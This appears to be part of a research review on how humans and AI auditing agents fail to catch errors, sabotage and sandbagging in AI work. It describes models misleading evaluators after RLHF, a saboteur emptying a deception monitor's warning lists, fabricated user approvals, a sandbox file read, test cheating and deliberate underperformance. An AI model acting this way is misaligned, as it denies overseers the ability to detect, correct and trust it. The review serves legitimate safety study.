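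Participants fixed 39% of the silent defects that came before the visible failure in the same half of the session. If the alertness prompted by that failure had merely worn off, the rate should have returned to about 39%, but it dropped to 9%. A single success might lead people to check less than they did at the start, but the 11 cases came from only six people, so chance is also a reasonable explanation. The gap did remain after adjusting for task difficulty.

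Across all cases, participants did about equally well before and after seeing a visible failure (39% and 40%). Everyone had already seen one by the second half, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Larger experiments would have to test whether a warning helps, and for how long.

### Training that rewards convincing answers

Researchers planted the defects in that experiment, but training can also make a model's own mistakes harder to spot. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate a model's answers, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict their ratings. Developers then train the first model to get high scores from the reward model. If the raters cannot tell a convincing wrong answer from a right one, both get the same reward, and training can make convincing wrong answers more common.

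*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this with two models that were small by 2024 standards. One read a long text, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to judge each answer. The other model wrote programs, and ten engineering and computing students had ten minutes to judge each one and could run their own tests. The table shows how often people accepted a wrong answer or program.

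| Task, and what the training rewarded | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, predicted approval by judges of the same task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, predicted approval by users of a public chatbot site | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the models' work more often, though it was barely more correct than before. The share of incorrect programs that evaluators caught fell from about 70% to 52%.

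The trained question-answering model backed wrong answers with invented statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. Its arguments were also more consistent, whereas the untrained model sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read, so evaluators relied on a few tests of their own. In one example, the evaluator accepted a program that passed all of these tests but only 27% of the full set. The evaluator rejected the untrained model's program for the same problem because it failed the evaluator's first test, although it passed 58% of the full set.

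Later work has cast doubt on how typical this is. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, argue that much of the effect may come from major bugs in the training. The software cut the texts so short that the model usually could not have found the answer, and the reward model was not given the texts at all. The model could therefore do no better than make a persuasive guess. Chandna and colleagues fixed these bugs in one of the three experiments and found no support for the original claim.

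One defence of the original setup is that people who check AI work in practice often have no time to read the source either. The critics also did not repeat the tests with people, so the finding that people became much worse at judging these particular models still stands. It is far less certain how much ordinary training contributes to the problem.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in an AI shopping assistant trained to satisfy customers immediately. When its data did not show whether a product had a feature the customer wanted, the assistant claimed that it did in 84.5% of cases, up from 20.9% before the training. When the data showed that the product lacked the feature, the rate rose from 11.8% to 67.9%. The share of answers with a perfect satisfaction rating rose to more than 80%. The model's internal probability estimates suggested that it still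 tracked the facts but had stopped reporting them.

After Liang and colleagues trained their models, the statements that did the most harm to buying decisions were literally true but misleading. For example, an investment assistant might mention a fund's strong past returns but leave out its high risk. A customer who checked each sentence would find nothing wrong. The models were small and trained only for immediate satisfaction, so the figures are weak evidence about the best current systems.

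### Judging a procedure from the text

People who rely on an audit often need to know what the auditor did as well as what the auditor concluded. Suppose an accountant tells an AI assistant to open 50 files one at a time. The assistant agrees, then summarises all 50 with a single command. Its report may look just like one based on reading every file.

*The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) tested whether people can tell from the text of a session if an AI followed its instructions. Ten volunteers without relevant expertise read the text from 29 matched pairs of sessions and judged whether the AI had complied fully, partly or only in words. Shin excluded one volunteer from the main result because that person had information about the AI's tool calls, the commands it had actually issued. The other nine barely agreed with one another, scoring 0.130 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.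 The AI had followed its instructions in 15 of the cases, and the majority did not recognise any of them.

That last figure is about honest work that raters failed to recognise, so it is closer to a false-alarm rate than to a rate of missed violations. It is also less striking than it looks, because random guessing would produce it about one time in ten. If nine people chose at random among three labels, a majority would pick the right one in only about 14% of cases, so there would be about a 10% chance of no correct majority in any of 15 cases.

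Six AI models that judged the same texts were right 40–53% of the time on average, compared with about 33% for guessing. A program that read the log of tool calls was right at least 95% of the time. But the program had the easier task of choosing between two labels, and the correct answers came from the same logs, so part of its advantage comes from the test's design.

A single author ran the experiment with volunteer raters, and the AI models are now old. The models' behaviour also depended heavily on the wording of the request. None of the six read the files individually when simply asked to check them, but four complied at least 90% of the time when explicitly told not to read them in a batch.

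Shin argues mathematically that no reader, human or AI, can reliably tell from a report's text what the AI did. This is certainly true when an honest and a dishonest session produce the same words, but often they will produce different ones. For example, if a file contains an odd figure that only someone who read it would know, a report that mentions the figure is some evidence that the AI read the file. Even so, asking for the log is a much better way to find out what the AI did than rereading the report.

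### Clearer displays of an agent's steps

Logs are long and tedious, so designers are trying to make them easier to review. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies at Microsoft Research, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. The agent searched the web, and its standard display listed every step with screenshots and summaries.

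In the first study, participants asked the agent how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts ended with a wrong answer. In six, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed.

The second study compared three kinds of summary. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers when shown a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65% when shown a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary was used with different tasks. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process looked reasonable. But a sensible plan can still go wrong at a single step, and a flowchart gives little sign of whether the agent carried out each step properly.

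For the third study, the researchers built a display around the list and linked each item to the relevant text and screenshots. Twelve new participants judged eight answers each, four with the standard display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong.

| | Standard display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when rejecting a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
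| Average confidence when rejecting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.54 | 4.23 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The gain in accuracy amounts to two judgements out of 48. The published averages imply that participants caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with each display, and that the two extra correct judgements came from fewer false alarms. The new display therefore made checking faster but did not help participants catch more errors, and those who missed an error were more confident with it. With only 11 missed errors per display, the true rise in confidence could be anything from negligible to very large.

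Part of the reason may be that the list repeated the agent's own account. The researchers prepared it by hand, but it showed a green tick even when the agent had wrongly logged a requirement as met. Such a tick can mislead a reviewer much as a wrong AI suggestion can mislead a radiologist. Participants could also redo the task themselves in a browser, which may have reduced the difference the display made. Several said they would not go to that much trouble in everyday life.

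### What confidence, effort and activity reveal

A manager who receives a reviewed document usually knows only that somebody approved it, and perhaps how confident the reviewer was or how long the review took. Confidence is a poor guide to whether the reviewer caught the errors. In the first half of the programming experiment, participants' average confidence was 4.30 when they had fixed the silent defect and 4.12 when they had missed it. With Microsoft's new display, people were on average more confident when they missed an error than when they caught one.

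Asking people how thoroughly they checked works a little better, but only for comparing checks by the same person. Sixteen participants in the programming experiment fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and they rated their checking 0.93 points higher on a five-point scale for the one they fixed. Between people, higher ratings were not associated with more time or more tests, so a manager could not use them to decide which of two reviewers had been more careful.

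The time participants spent is harder to interpret. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the silent defects they fixed and 5.8 minutes on those they missed, but some of the extra time went to repairing the defects and testing the code again. More time also does not guarantee a better check. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, yet their error rate rose from 31.3% to 45.7%.

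Visible activity can be a misleading sign of how well someone is reviewing. Dissanayake and colleagues found no link between participants' success and their typing speed or cursor movement. Those who fixed a defect spent 62% of the task not typing, perhaps because they were reading or thinking, compared with 43% for those who missed it. Eye movements and heart rate did not reliably indicate success either. Software that monitors reviewers' activity could easily flag careful readers as idle.

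A much better sign is whether the reviewer ran a test that would have given a different result if the work had been wrong. Participants produced evidence that could expose the silent defect in 35 cases and fixed 26 of them (74%). In the other 36 cases they fixed two. The strong link is partly inevitable, because people can hardly fix a defect they have no evidence of. But someone relying on a review can ask the reviewer what they tried, what result they expected and what they got. Even a person who cannot read Python can see that a billing program needs a test with a refund, and can ask whether anyone ran one.

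## AI agents that audit other AI models, and summaries that lose or double-count evidence

Companies that build AI models use other AI models to test them before release. The tests can produce thousands of simulated conversations, more than anyone will read in full, so an AI system condenses them into average scores and a summary report. In an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, such a system flagged sabotage in individual conversations with three models, but its report and average scores revealed only one of them. A researcher who read the conversations identified all three.

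### How an auditing agent works

An alignment audit examines whether a model behaves as its developer intends, including when it has a chance to deceive people or get around their restrictions. An auditing agent is an AI system that carries out most of the audit. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of the same model, describes such an audit in detail. A system card is a developer's published report on a new model's abilities and risks.

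The audit starts from about 2,100 seed instructions, which are short descriptions of scenarios, most of them written by hand. A seed might call for a user who claims a permission that the model cannot verify. An investigator model turns the seed into a simulated conversation with the model under test, playing the user itself. It either invents the results of the tested model's actions or gives that model real software on an isolated computer, and it can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A judge model then reads the transcript and scores it on several dozen dimensions, such as deceiving the user or claiming to have finished an unfinished task. Anthropic runs about 4,100 sessions for each model and averages the scores on each dimension.

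The average scores depend on the seed instructions, since more tempting scenarios draw more bad behaviour from the same model. Anthropic therefore advises using the scores mainly to compare models. Anthropic's *Petri* introduces an open-source tool that outsiders can use to run similar audits. With 111 seed instructions, the tool drew deception, cooperation with misuse and other unwanted behaviour from a group of 14 leading models.

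### Three saboteurs and two harmless models

An auditing game tests auditors by giving them systems with problems that the organisers planted. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, set up such a game with five versions of a Claude model. Three sabotaged Anthropic's own work, for instance by deleting data or breaking code, and two did not. The researchers had not trained the saboteurs to evade an audit.

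A lighter version of Anthropic's usual audit, run on all five models, produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 seeds. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, then had two hours to work out which models were saboteurs. He classified all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The table compares his results with the auditing agent's.

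| | Most blatant saboteur | Two other saboteurs | Two harmless models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes on individual transcripts | Flagged sabotage | Almost always flagged sabotage | Flagged some odd behaviour |
| Agent's average scores | Clearly raised | No higher than the harmless models' | Baseline for the comparison |
| Agent's overall report | Gave clear examples | Did not flag sabotage | Not saboteurs |
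| Human auditor | Identified | Identified | Cleared, with some concerns |

Someone tossing a coin for each model would get all five right once in 32 attempts, so the score alone is modest evidence of skill. The transcripts Bowman found are much stronger evidence. In one, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitored AI output for signs of deception. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs and reported that the program was fixed. The monitor would then have run smoothly but detected nothing, which makes this a silent defect.

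In another transcript, a model's private reasoning referred to its "hidden goal to sabotage Anthropic". Anyone who opened this transcript could have understood the remark, whereas the first transcript takes some knowledge of code to understand. The model was one of the two saboteurs that the overall report did not flag, so someone who read only the report would not have learned of the remark.

### How the flags disappeared

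The evidence in the individual transcripts got lost in the overall results. All five models, including the two harmless ones, behaved erratically in many conversations, and Treutlein and colleagues think this probably hid the sabotage in the averages. The overall report also left out incriminating examples that the agent had described in its notes on single transcripts.

Rare events can have little effect on an average score. Suppose 2,080 of a model's 2,100 transcripts score 2 out of 10 for misbehaviour, while the other 20 reveal sabotage and score 9. Those 20 raise the average by 20 × 7/2,100, or about 0.07 points. A harmless model that is slightly more erratic in every conversation could easily have a higher average. Sorting the transcripts by score, however, would put the 20 that reveal sabotage at the top of the list.

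Bowman read the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A score for bizarre behaviour was especially useful. An average score describes how a model typically behaves, but the decision to release the model may depend on the worst thing it did. A count of high-scoring transcripts, with a link to each, would preserve more evidence of the worst behaviour and let readers look up the transcripts.

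Somebody would still have to judge what the flagged transcripts mean, because harmless models can produce alarming transcripts too. One of the two harmless models in the game gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. Bowman found no other clear examples of sabotage by that model and kept his estimate of the probability that it was a saboteur below 50%.

Adding a person helps only if that person checks the evidence. In *Who Does What in AI Auditing?*, Park, Barreto and colleagues (2026) asked 71 people to provoke failures in an AI shopping assistant, with and without AI help. The help raised the share of successful attacks from 4.0% to 14.2%. But the auditors often accepted the AI's list of failures and its draft report with little change, although they were supposed to make the final judgement. A company could truthfully describe both this process and Bowman's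 as audits with a human in the loop.

Park and colleagues also interviewed four specialists who act on such audits. The specialists wanted to know which areas the audit had covered, to be able to reproduce the successful attacks, and to see evaluations of the auditing agents, none of which would be possible with only a summary of the failures found.

### Limits of the experiment

The agent would have caught all three saboteurs by itself, instead of one in three, if the comparison had been with a normal released model. Treutlein and colleagues point out that the released version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much less than any of the five models. But the two harmless models also scored significantly worse than the released version, so the averages would have cast suspicion on all five without showing which were saboteurs. That may be enough for a decision about release, since a false alarm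 leads to further investigation.

In other ways the game was easier than a real audit. The saboteurs sometimes damaged coding work unrelated to Anthropic, which gave the auditor more chances to catch them. The agent could also read the models' private reasoning and start sentences for them to finish. Some of the confessions it obtained this way might not occur in a model that had acquired its goal naturally. But the auditor also found acts of sabotage by all three models, so the result probably does not depend on the confessions. Bowman also missed some evidence. One model, given the words "The next time I'm deployed," continued with a plan to sabotage Anthropic.

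A model that recognised the audit could behave well until it was over. A model that deliberately worked slightly below its ability might also escape detection, because no single transcript would clearly show it. To detect this, an auditor would need to compare average performance across many tasks, which Treutlein and colleagues have not seen their agents do effectively.

### What auditing agents find and overlook

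Earlier agents often failed to find the problem at all. In July 2025, Anthropic reported on an investigator agent that played a game previously given to human research teams. The agent had to uncover a hidden goal in a model trained to keep it secret. It succeeded in 13% of attempts under realistic conditions, and often failed because it fixed on an early idea and stopped looking for others. When another layer of AI ran many investigations in parallel and pooled their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

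If each attempt had an independent 13% chance of success, four attempts would include at least one success 43% of the time. Pooling many investigations should therefore have done better than 42%, unless the attempts tended to fail together or the pooling step overlooked some correct answers. Three of the four human teams had found the goal. Anthropic had also used this game while developing the agent, so the figures may overstate its ability. A second agent, which ran hundreds of probing conversations in parallel, found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person had to review the transcripts.

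*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, March 2026) reported a much larger test, with 56 models, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours. The behaviours included flattering the user and subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. All the models had been trained not to admit their behaviour. An investigator agent examined each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses per attempt. With ordinary conversation alone, one of its guesses was right in 35.5% of attempts. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by having a second AI model write many varied texts for the tested model to continue.

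The agent's success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9% when it could read Petri's ready-made audit summaries of 50 conversations with the tested model. The summaries helped with some behaviours and hurt with others. With them, the agent recognised models that deferred to mistaken users in 41 of 64 attempts, up from 17, but recognised models that withheld information out of concern for animals in only 37, down from 60.

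Part of the explanation is that agents with the summaries investigated less. They questioned the tested model about a third as often, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as whether the model was trying to preserve itself, which was not one of the planted behaviours. The effect resembles automation bias in people. Sometimes agents misread the right evidence in the summaries. For one model, the summaries accurately described it growing increasingly enthusiastic as a conversation went on, but agents concluded that it was trying to please the user.

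Today's best auditing agents may do better than these percentages, because the investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, an older and smaller model. But the test favoured the agent, which knew there was a behaviour to find and had ten guesses. All 56 models had a planted behaviour, so the results give no false-alarm rate. The success rate also depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. It averaged 51.3% across the tools for the easiest group of models and 22.2% for the hardest, and nobody knows which group a real hidden problem would resemble.

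### Audit scores in system cards

Developers now use audit scores as headline results. In the system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic called it the company's "most aligned model to date on our automated behavioral audit". This claim compares Opus 5 with its predecessors on one set of scenarios, but a lay reader could take it as a statement about how safe the model is. The later Mythos 5.1 scored slightly worse than Opus 5 and better than Mythos 5.

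Anthropic looks at more than the averages. For Mythos 5.1, its staff also reviewed hundreds of transcripts by hand, monitored how the model behaved in internal use and analysed its internal workings. The card lists seven blind spots in the audit, so a non-expert can see where the clean results do not apply. For example, most conversations are in English, and the audit covers few very long tasks, impossible tasks or situations where several AI systems work together.

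Outside evaluators have caught several recent incidents that Anthropic's own tests missed. In one, a testing partner ran Fable 5.1 in a sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it from the rest of the computer. The model could send code to a program outside the sandbox, and in one of thousands of trials it used this to read files it should not have been able to see. The partner searched its older results and found that Fable 5 had done the same on the same test. Anthropic rates the incident as minor because the model did not hide what it did or change anything outside the test.

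Other incidents, in cybersecurity tests, led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low". The company had become less certain of its assessment. Public databases collect reported AI incidents, but none is as complete as the cancer registries used to find cancers that breast screening missed.

Rare behaviour is hard for any such audit to detect. If a model does something dangerous in one session out of 10,000, the chance of it happening at all in 4,100 sessions is about 34%, and a single occurrence would hardly change the average.

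### How an assessment can mislead without intent

These failures can occur even when an AI system is not trying to deceive its readers. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that honest AI agents doing research could produce safety assessments that are convincing but disastrously wrong. Its four authors work at the UK government's AI Security Institute. The paper examines a plan in which AI agents do a growing share of the research on whether the next, more capable generation of AI is safe. That research ends with an estimate of the probability that the new model is not scheming (secretly pursuing a goal of its own).

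Some tasks in alignment research have clear criteria, such as proving a theorem. Others depend on judgements that people get systematically wrong, such as how much an experiment on a weak model reveals about a stronger one. Researchers cannot release a possibly dangerous model to see what it does, so they measure substitutes, such as its behaviour in simulated scenarios, and must judge how relevant the results are. In *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, which describes AI agents working on ten such failures, Anthropic cautions that evaluations like Petri are only proxies for real-world misalignment.

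If people train an agent by rewarding the judgements they approve of, it will learn their mistakes along with their knowledge. Most sciences correct such mistakes eventually. Physicists once believed that light travelled through an invisible aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity changed their minds. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI safety researchers may not get the same chance, because the first clear sign that an assessment was wrong could be the harm done by the released model.

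Human researchers make bad judgements too, so the argument also has to show that AI makes the problem worse. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons to expect this:

- Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they overlook.
- AI agents make mistakes that people would not think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for example, and so reveal to the tested model what the test is about.
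- Agents can produce research so quickly that reviewers have to hurry.
- Safety arguments about very advanced AI may use concepts that no human can follow.
- Agents built on the same model and training data are likely to make the same mistakes.

The evidence for these reasons is uneven. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues, training made wrong answers more convincing. This supports the first reason, though bugs may have caused part of the effect. The fourth reason concerns future systems, but people can still follow most current research. Bowkis and colleagues also accept that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch. They do not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research of similar difficulty, which would be the most direct test of their claim.

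### Models that overstate their work

AI models already misreport what they have done, which is evidence for the argument. Bowkis and colleagues cite the developers' own tests on impossible coding tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat in 45% of cases, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have completed the task in 29%.

The testers chose tasks with no honest way to succeed, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary work. But an AI auditor can face a similar task if a company asks it to establish that a system is safe and the available evidence cannot settle the question. The honest response is to report that the audit is unfinished. The tests suggest that a model in this position may report success instead.

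Newer models misreport their own work less often on ordinary tasks. Anthropic searched training records for cases where a model's final account contradicted what it had done. On the same set of tasks, the rate was 0.59% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for the newer Mythos 5.1. The search counted only clear-cut cases, so the true rates are probably higher. Even at 0.18%, an agent that wrote up 4,100 audit sessions would misreport about seven of them.

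Progress on omissions is less clear. In the audit, Mythos 5.1 was less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had completed a task, but it scored about the same as other recent models on leaving out important facts. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.8, did better on a narrower test. It left failures out of 3.7% of its summaries of coding work, compared with 27.6% for Claude Mythos Preview, according to *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critical review on LessWrong.

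A few incidents from Anthropic's internal use of Fable 5.1 show what such misreporting could do to an audit trail. In one, the model needed a user's explicit approval before deleting something, and it satisfied the check with a made-up quotation from the user. In another, the model had to count consecutive alerts that had received no human response. It claimed that a person with an invented name had told it "well done Claude!", and it reset the count to zero.

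Anthropic found behaviour like the first in fewer than one in 10,000 of the responses it monitored, and behaviour like the second in fewer than one in 100,000. But both fabrications went into the records that a later auditor would use to establish whether a person had been in control. The record would appear complete, so the auditor would have to ask the user or look at the original messages to check them.

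### Ten clean studies that share an assumption

A reader can overestimate the combined evidence from several studies even if each one is honest and correctly reported. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each offer evidence that a new model is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI models behave and that theory is false, they may all be wrong. Their evidence is correlated, so a reader who treats it as independent counts the same evidence several times.

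To illustrate the size of the error, suppose there is a 20% chance that a model is unsafe, so the odds are 0.2/0.8, or 0.25. Suppose also that a safe model always passes a study and an unsafe one passes half the time. Each clean study then halves the odds. After ten independent clean studies, the odds are 0.25/2¹⁰, or 0.000244, which leaves a 0.024% chance that the model is unsafe.

Suppose there is also a 10% chance that all ten studies share a false assumption, which would make every study come out clean whether or not the model was safe. An unsafe model would then pass all ten with a probability of 0.1 + 0.9/2¹⁰, or about 0.101. After ten clean studies, the odds that the model is unsafe are 0.25 × 0.101, or about 0.025, which is a probability of about 2.5%. That is about a hundred times the first result, even though the ten studies are the same.

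| Number of clean studies | Chance the model is unsafe, if the studies are independent | Chance the model is unsafe, if they share the doubtful assumption |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 11% | 12% |
| 3 | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 3.1% |
| 10 | 0.024% | 2.5% |
| 20 | 0.00002% | 2.4% |

After the first few studies, more of the same kind add almost nothing. Going from ten to twenty lowers the risk from 2.5% to 2.4%. One further study of the same strength that does not depend on the assumption would lower it to about 1.2%. Most of the remaining risk comes from the 10% chance that the assumption is false, which is itself a guess. If that chance were 1%, the risk after ten studies would be about 0.3%, still more than ten times the figure for independent studies. The risk can therefore depend more on how likely the assumption is to be false, a judgement the report may never mention, than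 on the number of clean results.

Almost every alignment audit depends on the assumption that a model behaves in tests as it does in real use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) is a post about the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. It discusses a score for whether a model treated the situation as a test and let this affect what it did. An AI investigator with access to the model's internal workings reviewed the audit transcripts, and a judge model scored them. For Mythos 5.2, 43% of transcripts reached the level at which awareness of the test affected a real choice, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1.

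This doesn't mean that 43% of the results are wrong, because the effect on the choice may have been small or harmless. cheema objects that Anthropic says little or nothing about how large the effect was or whether it made the model look better or worse. The *Construct validity* review describes an earlier experiment that provides a hint. When Anthropic suppressed Opus 4.8's internal signs of recognising a test, the model deceived people and left out important facts somewhat more often. But suppressing an unrelated internal pattern also reduced how often the model mentioned being tested, so the cause of the change is uncertain.

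The auditing models are another common source of error. To audit Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used Mythos 5 and a variant of it as investigators, and Mythos 5 as the judge. It then asked Mythos 5 to compare a near-final draft of the alignment section with the company's internal discussions. Mythos 5 described the draft as accurate, but noted that its list of blind spots omitted the limited coverage of certain rare and serious behaviours. Anthropic published this review and replied that no feasible number of sessions could measure such behaviours well.

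The review was useful because Mythos 5 could read discussions that no outsider sees, and it found omissions. But it did not independently confirm the audit, since the same model had run many of the conversations and scored all of them. If Mythos 5 tended to overlook some kind of deception as a judge, it would probably overlook it as a reviewer too.

The *Construct validity* review raises the same objection to the audit of Opus 4.8, in which its predecessor, Opus 4.7, did much of the screening and scoring. Anthropic had tested whether the judge gave better marks to work labelled as Claude's, but the review points out that this test can detect favouritism and not mistakes that both models make. The AI Security Institute and the testing company Andon Labs added some independence by running their own tests of Opus 4.8, though they covered fewer scenarios.

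### Whether human research would do better

Human research has some of the same faults. Scientists in one field share theories and methods, and ten human teams that relied on the same false assumption would leave the same 2.5% risk as ten AI agents. Bowkis and colleagues list shared human biases as a source of correlated error, and give the example of the aether, about which almost a whole profession was wrong. Researchers whose careers depend on publication also have reasons to produce work that reviewers like.

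Ten copies of one AI model have more in common than ten human teams do, because the copies have the same training, while the teams have usually had different teachers and experiences. A company could reduce the overlap by using models from several developers, though these learn from much of the same public text. In either case, a reader without expertise can ask what all the studies assume, and which of their results would have been different if that assumption were false.

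AI auditors can also be tested repeatedly on the same problem, an advantage that Bowkis and colleagues give less weight. A human team cannot play the same auditing game twice, because it knows the answer after the first time. Anthropic pointed out in 2025 that an AI agent can restart from the same state as often as researchers like, which lets them measure how often it succeeds and which tools help. Nobody has comparable figures for the serious errors that financial auditors miss. But the measurements apply only to planted problems, and real ones may be harder to find.

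The remedies that Bowkis and colleagues discuss have their own weaknesses. A reader could rely on a few key studies, which are easier to combine than hundreds, but would then have to trust whoever chose them. Alternatively, one agent could condense a large body of research into a few new studies, which researchers would score by how well a second agent could predict the original conclusions from them. An audit report could be tested similarly, by having a second agent predict from the report alone what kinds of behaviour had been flagged in the individual transcripts. In Anthropic's game, the second agent would have had little reason to predict sabotage for two of the three saboteurs.

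## Deliberate underperformance in tests and audits

Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability, and it can spoil an AI audit in two ways. The model being tested may hide a dangerous skill by doing badly on purpose, so that its developer releases it with too few safeguards. Or the AI system carrying out the audit may search less thoroughly than it could, or find a problem and not report it. The auditing agent that overlooked two saboteurs in its summary for Treutlein and colleagues probably made an honest mistake, but a sandbagging agent could have written the same summary.

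### Why a low score does not reveal its cause

A model that scores 30% on a test of hacking skills may lack those skills, refuse to use them, or get questions wrong on purpose. A reader of the transcripts can usually spot refusals, but an automatic scorer may count them as wrong answers. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell which of the three happened. An audit report that lists no problems is just as ambiguous, because the AI auditor may have found nothing, declined to look, or left out what it found.

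*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) gives an example of a deliberate error that looks like an ordinary mistake. A question asks how many musical instruments are in a list of 11 instruments, a couch and four chairs. A small model answered 6. A much larger model, which the researchers had trained to imitate the small one, answered 8 and gave an explanation that reads like a careless count. When the researchers added a password to the prompt, the large model answered 11.

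The password contains no information about musical instruments, so the better answer shows that the model already had the ability. The most direct way to distinguish sandbagging from honest failure is to change something that should not affect ability and see whether performance changes. Auditors of a real model don't have a password, so they have to find another change that works.

In 2024, van der Weij and colleagues showed that language models could adjust their performance to resemble that of weaker systems. That same year, Greenblatt and colleagues used passwords to study hidden abilities. A model could also hide an ability without intending to, for example if a developer tries to erase dangerous knowledge from it but only suppresses that knowledge. The danger to anyone relying on the test score is much the same either way.

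### An auditing game with two sandbaggers

Taylor and colleagues, most of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, ran an auditing game to test whether current methods can detect sandbagging. The institute's announcement, *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, warns that undetected sandbagging could lead to incorrect safety assessments and policy decisions.

One team prepared five models, two of which were sandbagging, and a second team of three or four auditors had to work out which ones and in which tests. The tests covered reasoning, coding, difficult science questions, noughts and crosses, and capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model searches a computer system for a hidden piece of text. The first team also gave some models, including honest ones, odd but harmless habits to see whether the auditors would mistake these for concealment.

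The auditors had far more access than an ordinary customer. They could read every transcript, change any input and inspect the models' internal workings, and they had a small, trusted model for comparison. But they did not know how the other team had made the models. In the first phase, they had 160 working hours and could not train the models. In the second, they had another 80 hours and could train each model on up to 16 correct solutions per test. The table shows how likely they thought each model was to be sandbagging.

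| Model | What it really was | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagger in many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagger in capture-the-flag only | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, overused double negatives | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Honest, sometimes switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Honest, a padded copy of the trusted model | 95% | 95% |

The auditors classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second. Neither total is evidence of skill, because someone tossing a coin for each model would get at most one right 19% of the time and at most two right half the time. In the first phase they cleared only Cedar, the broader of the two sandbaggers, writing that they were confident "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar".

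Even the auditors' correct verdict on Oak was based partly on a mistake. They were 92% sure that it was sandbagging in the reasoning test, where it was not, and 75% sure that it was sandbagging in capture-the-flag, where it was. Taylor and colleagues suspect that the auditors exaggerated these probabilities to meet the game's conditions for winning.

The auditors had done much better in a practice round with simpler models. They caught one of the two that were sandbagging, moderately suspected the other, and made no false accusations.

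### Which methods worked

| Method | Cedar | Oak | Honest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading transcripts | Nothing suspicious | Some suspicious errors | Many false alarms |
| Trying different prompts | Little improvement | Some improvement | Often improved as much |
| Measuring internal signs of deception | Clear signs in many tests | No usable result | Several false alarms |
| Training on one correct solution to the same test | Full ability returned | Full ability returned, but only tried after the game | Some improved by about 10 points |
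| Training on a solution to a different test | Large improvement | Almost none | Some improvement |

AI agents helped read the transcripts, and one reported "strong evidence of sandbagging" in Baobab, an honest model. It cited nonsensical arithmetic and a score of 49.9%, which it took for an attempt to look neither weak nor strong. The errors were real but not deliberate. A lay reader would have found the report persuasive because it cited specific examples and a precise figure.

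The organisers made Yew by copying the trusted comparison model and adding inactive layers so that it looked larger. The auditors expected a larger model to be more capable, so they found Yew's mistakes suspicious, even though the trusted model made the same kinds of mistakes.

Changing the prompt was no more reliable. The auditors tried 16 system prompts, including Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements. Honest models often improved as much as the sandbagging ones, and different models responded to different prompts, so the trusted model was a poor guide to how much improvement was normal.

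The best method in the first phase was a probe, a simple statistical classifier that reads the activity inside a model. The auditors trained it on each model's activity when they told the model to play an honest or a dishonest character. The probe gave high readings for Cedar across many tests. But Baobab's double negatives also set it off, and the auditors noticed this but could not correct for it. They did not trust the probe enough to change their verdict on Cedar. Their caution was justified for Oak, where their own checks showed that the probe did not work.

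Training the models was more effective. The auditors trained each suspect model on a stronger model's correct answer to a single test question. Cedar's scores rose sharply, especially where it had been sandbagging most. The auditors ran out of time to train Oak on capture-the-flag during the game, and training it on other tests had not helped, so they wrongly became less suspicious of it. When the researchers tried the capture-the-flag training after the game, Oak's score on that test rose by about 35 points.

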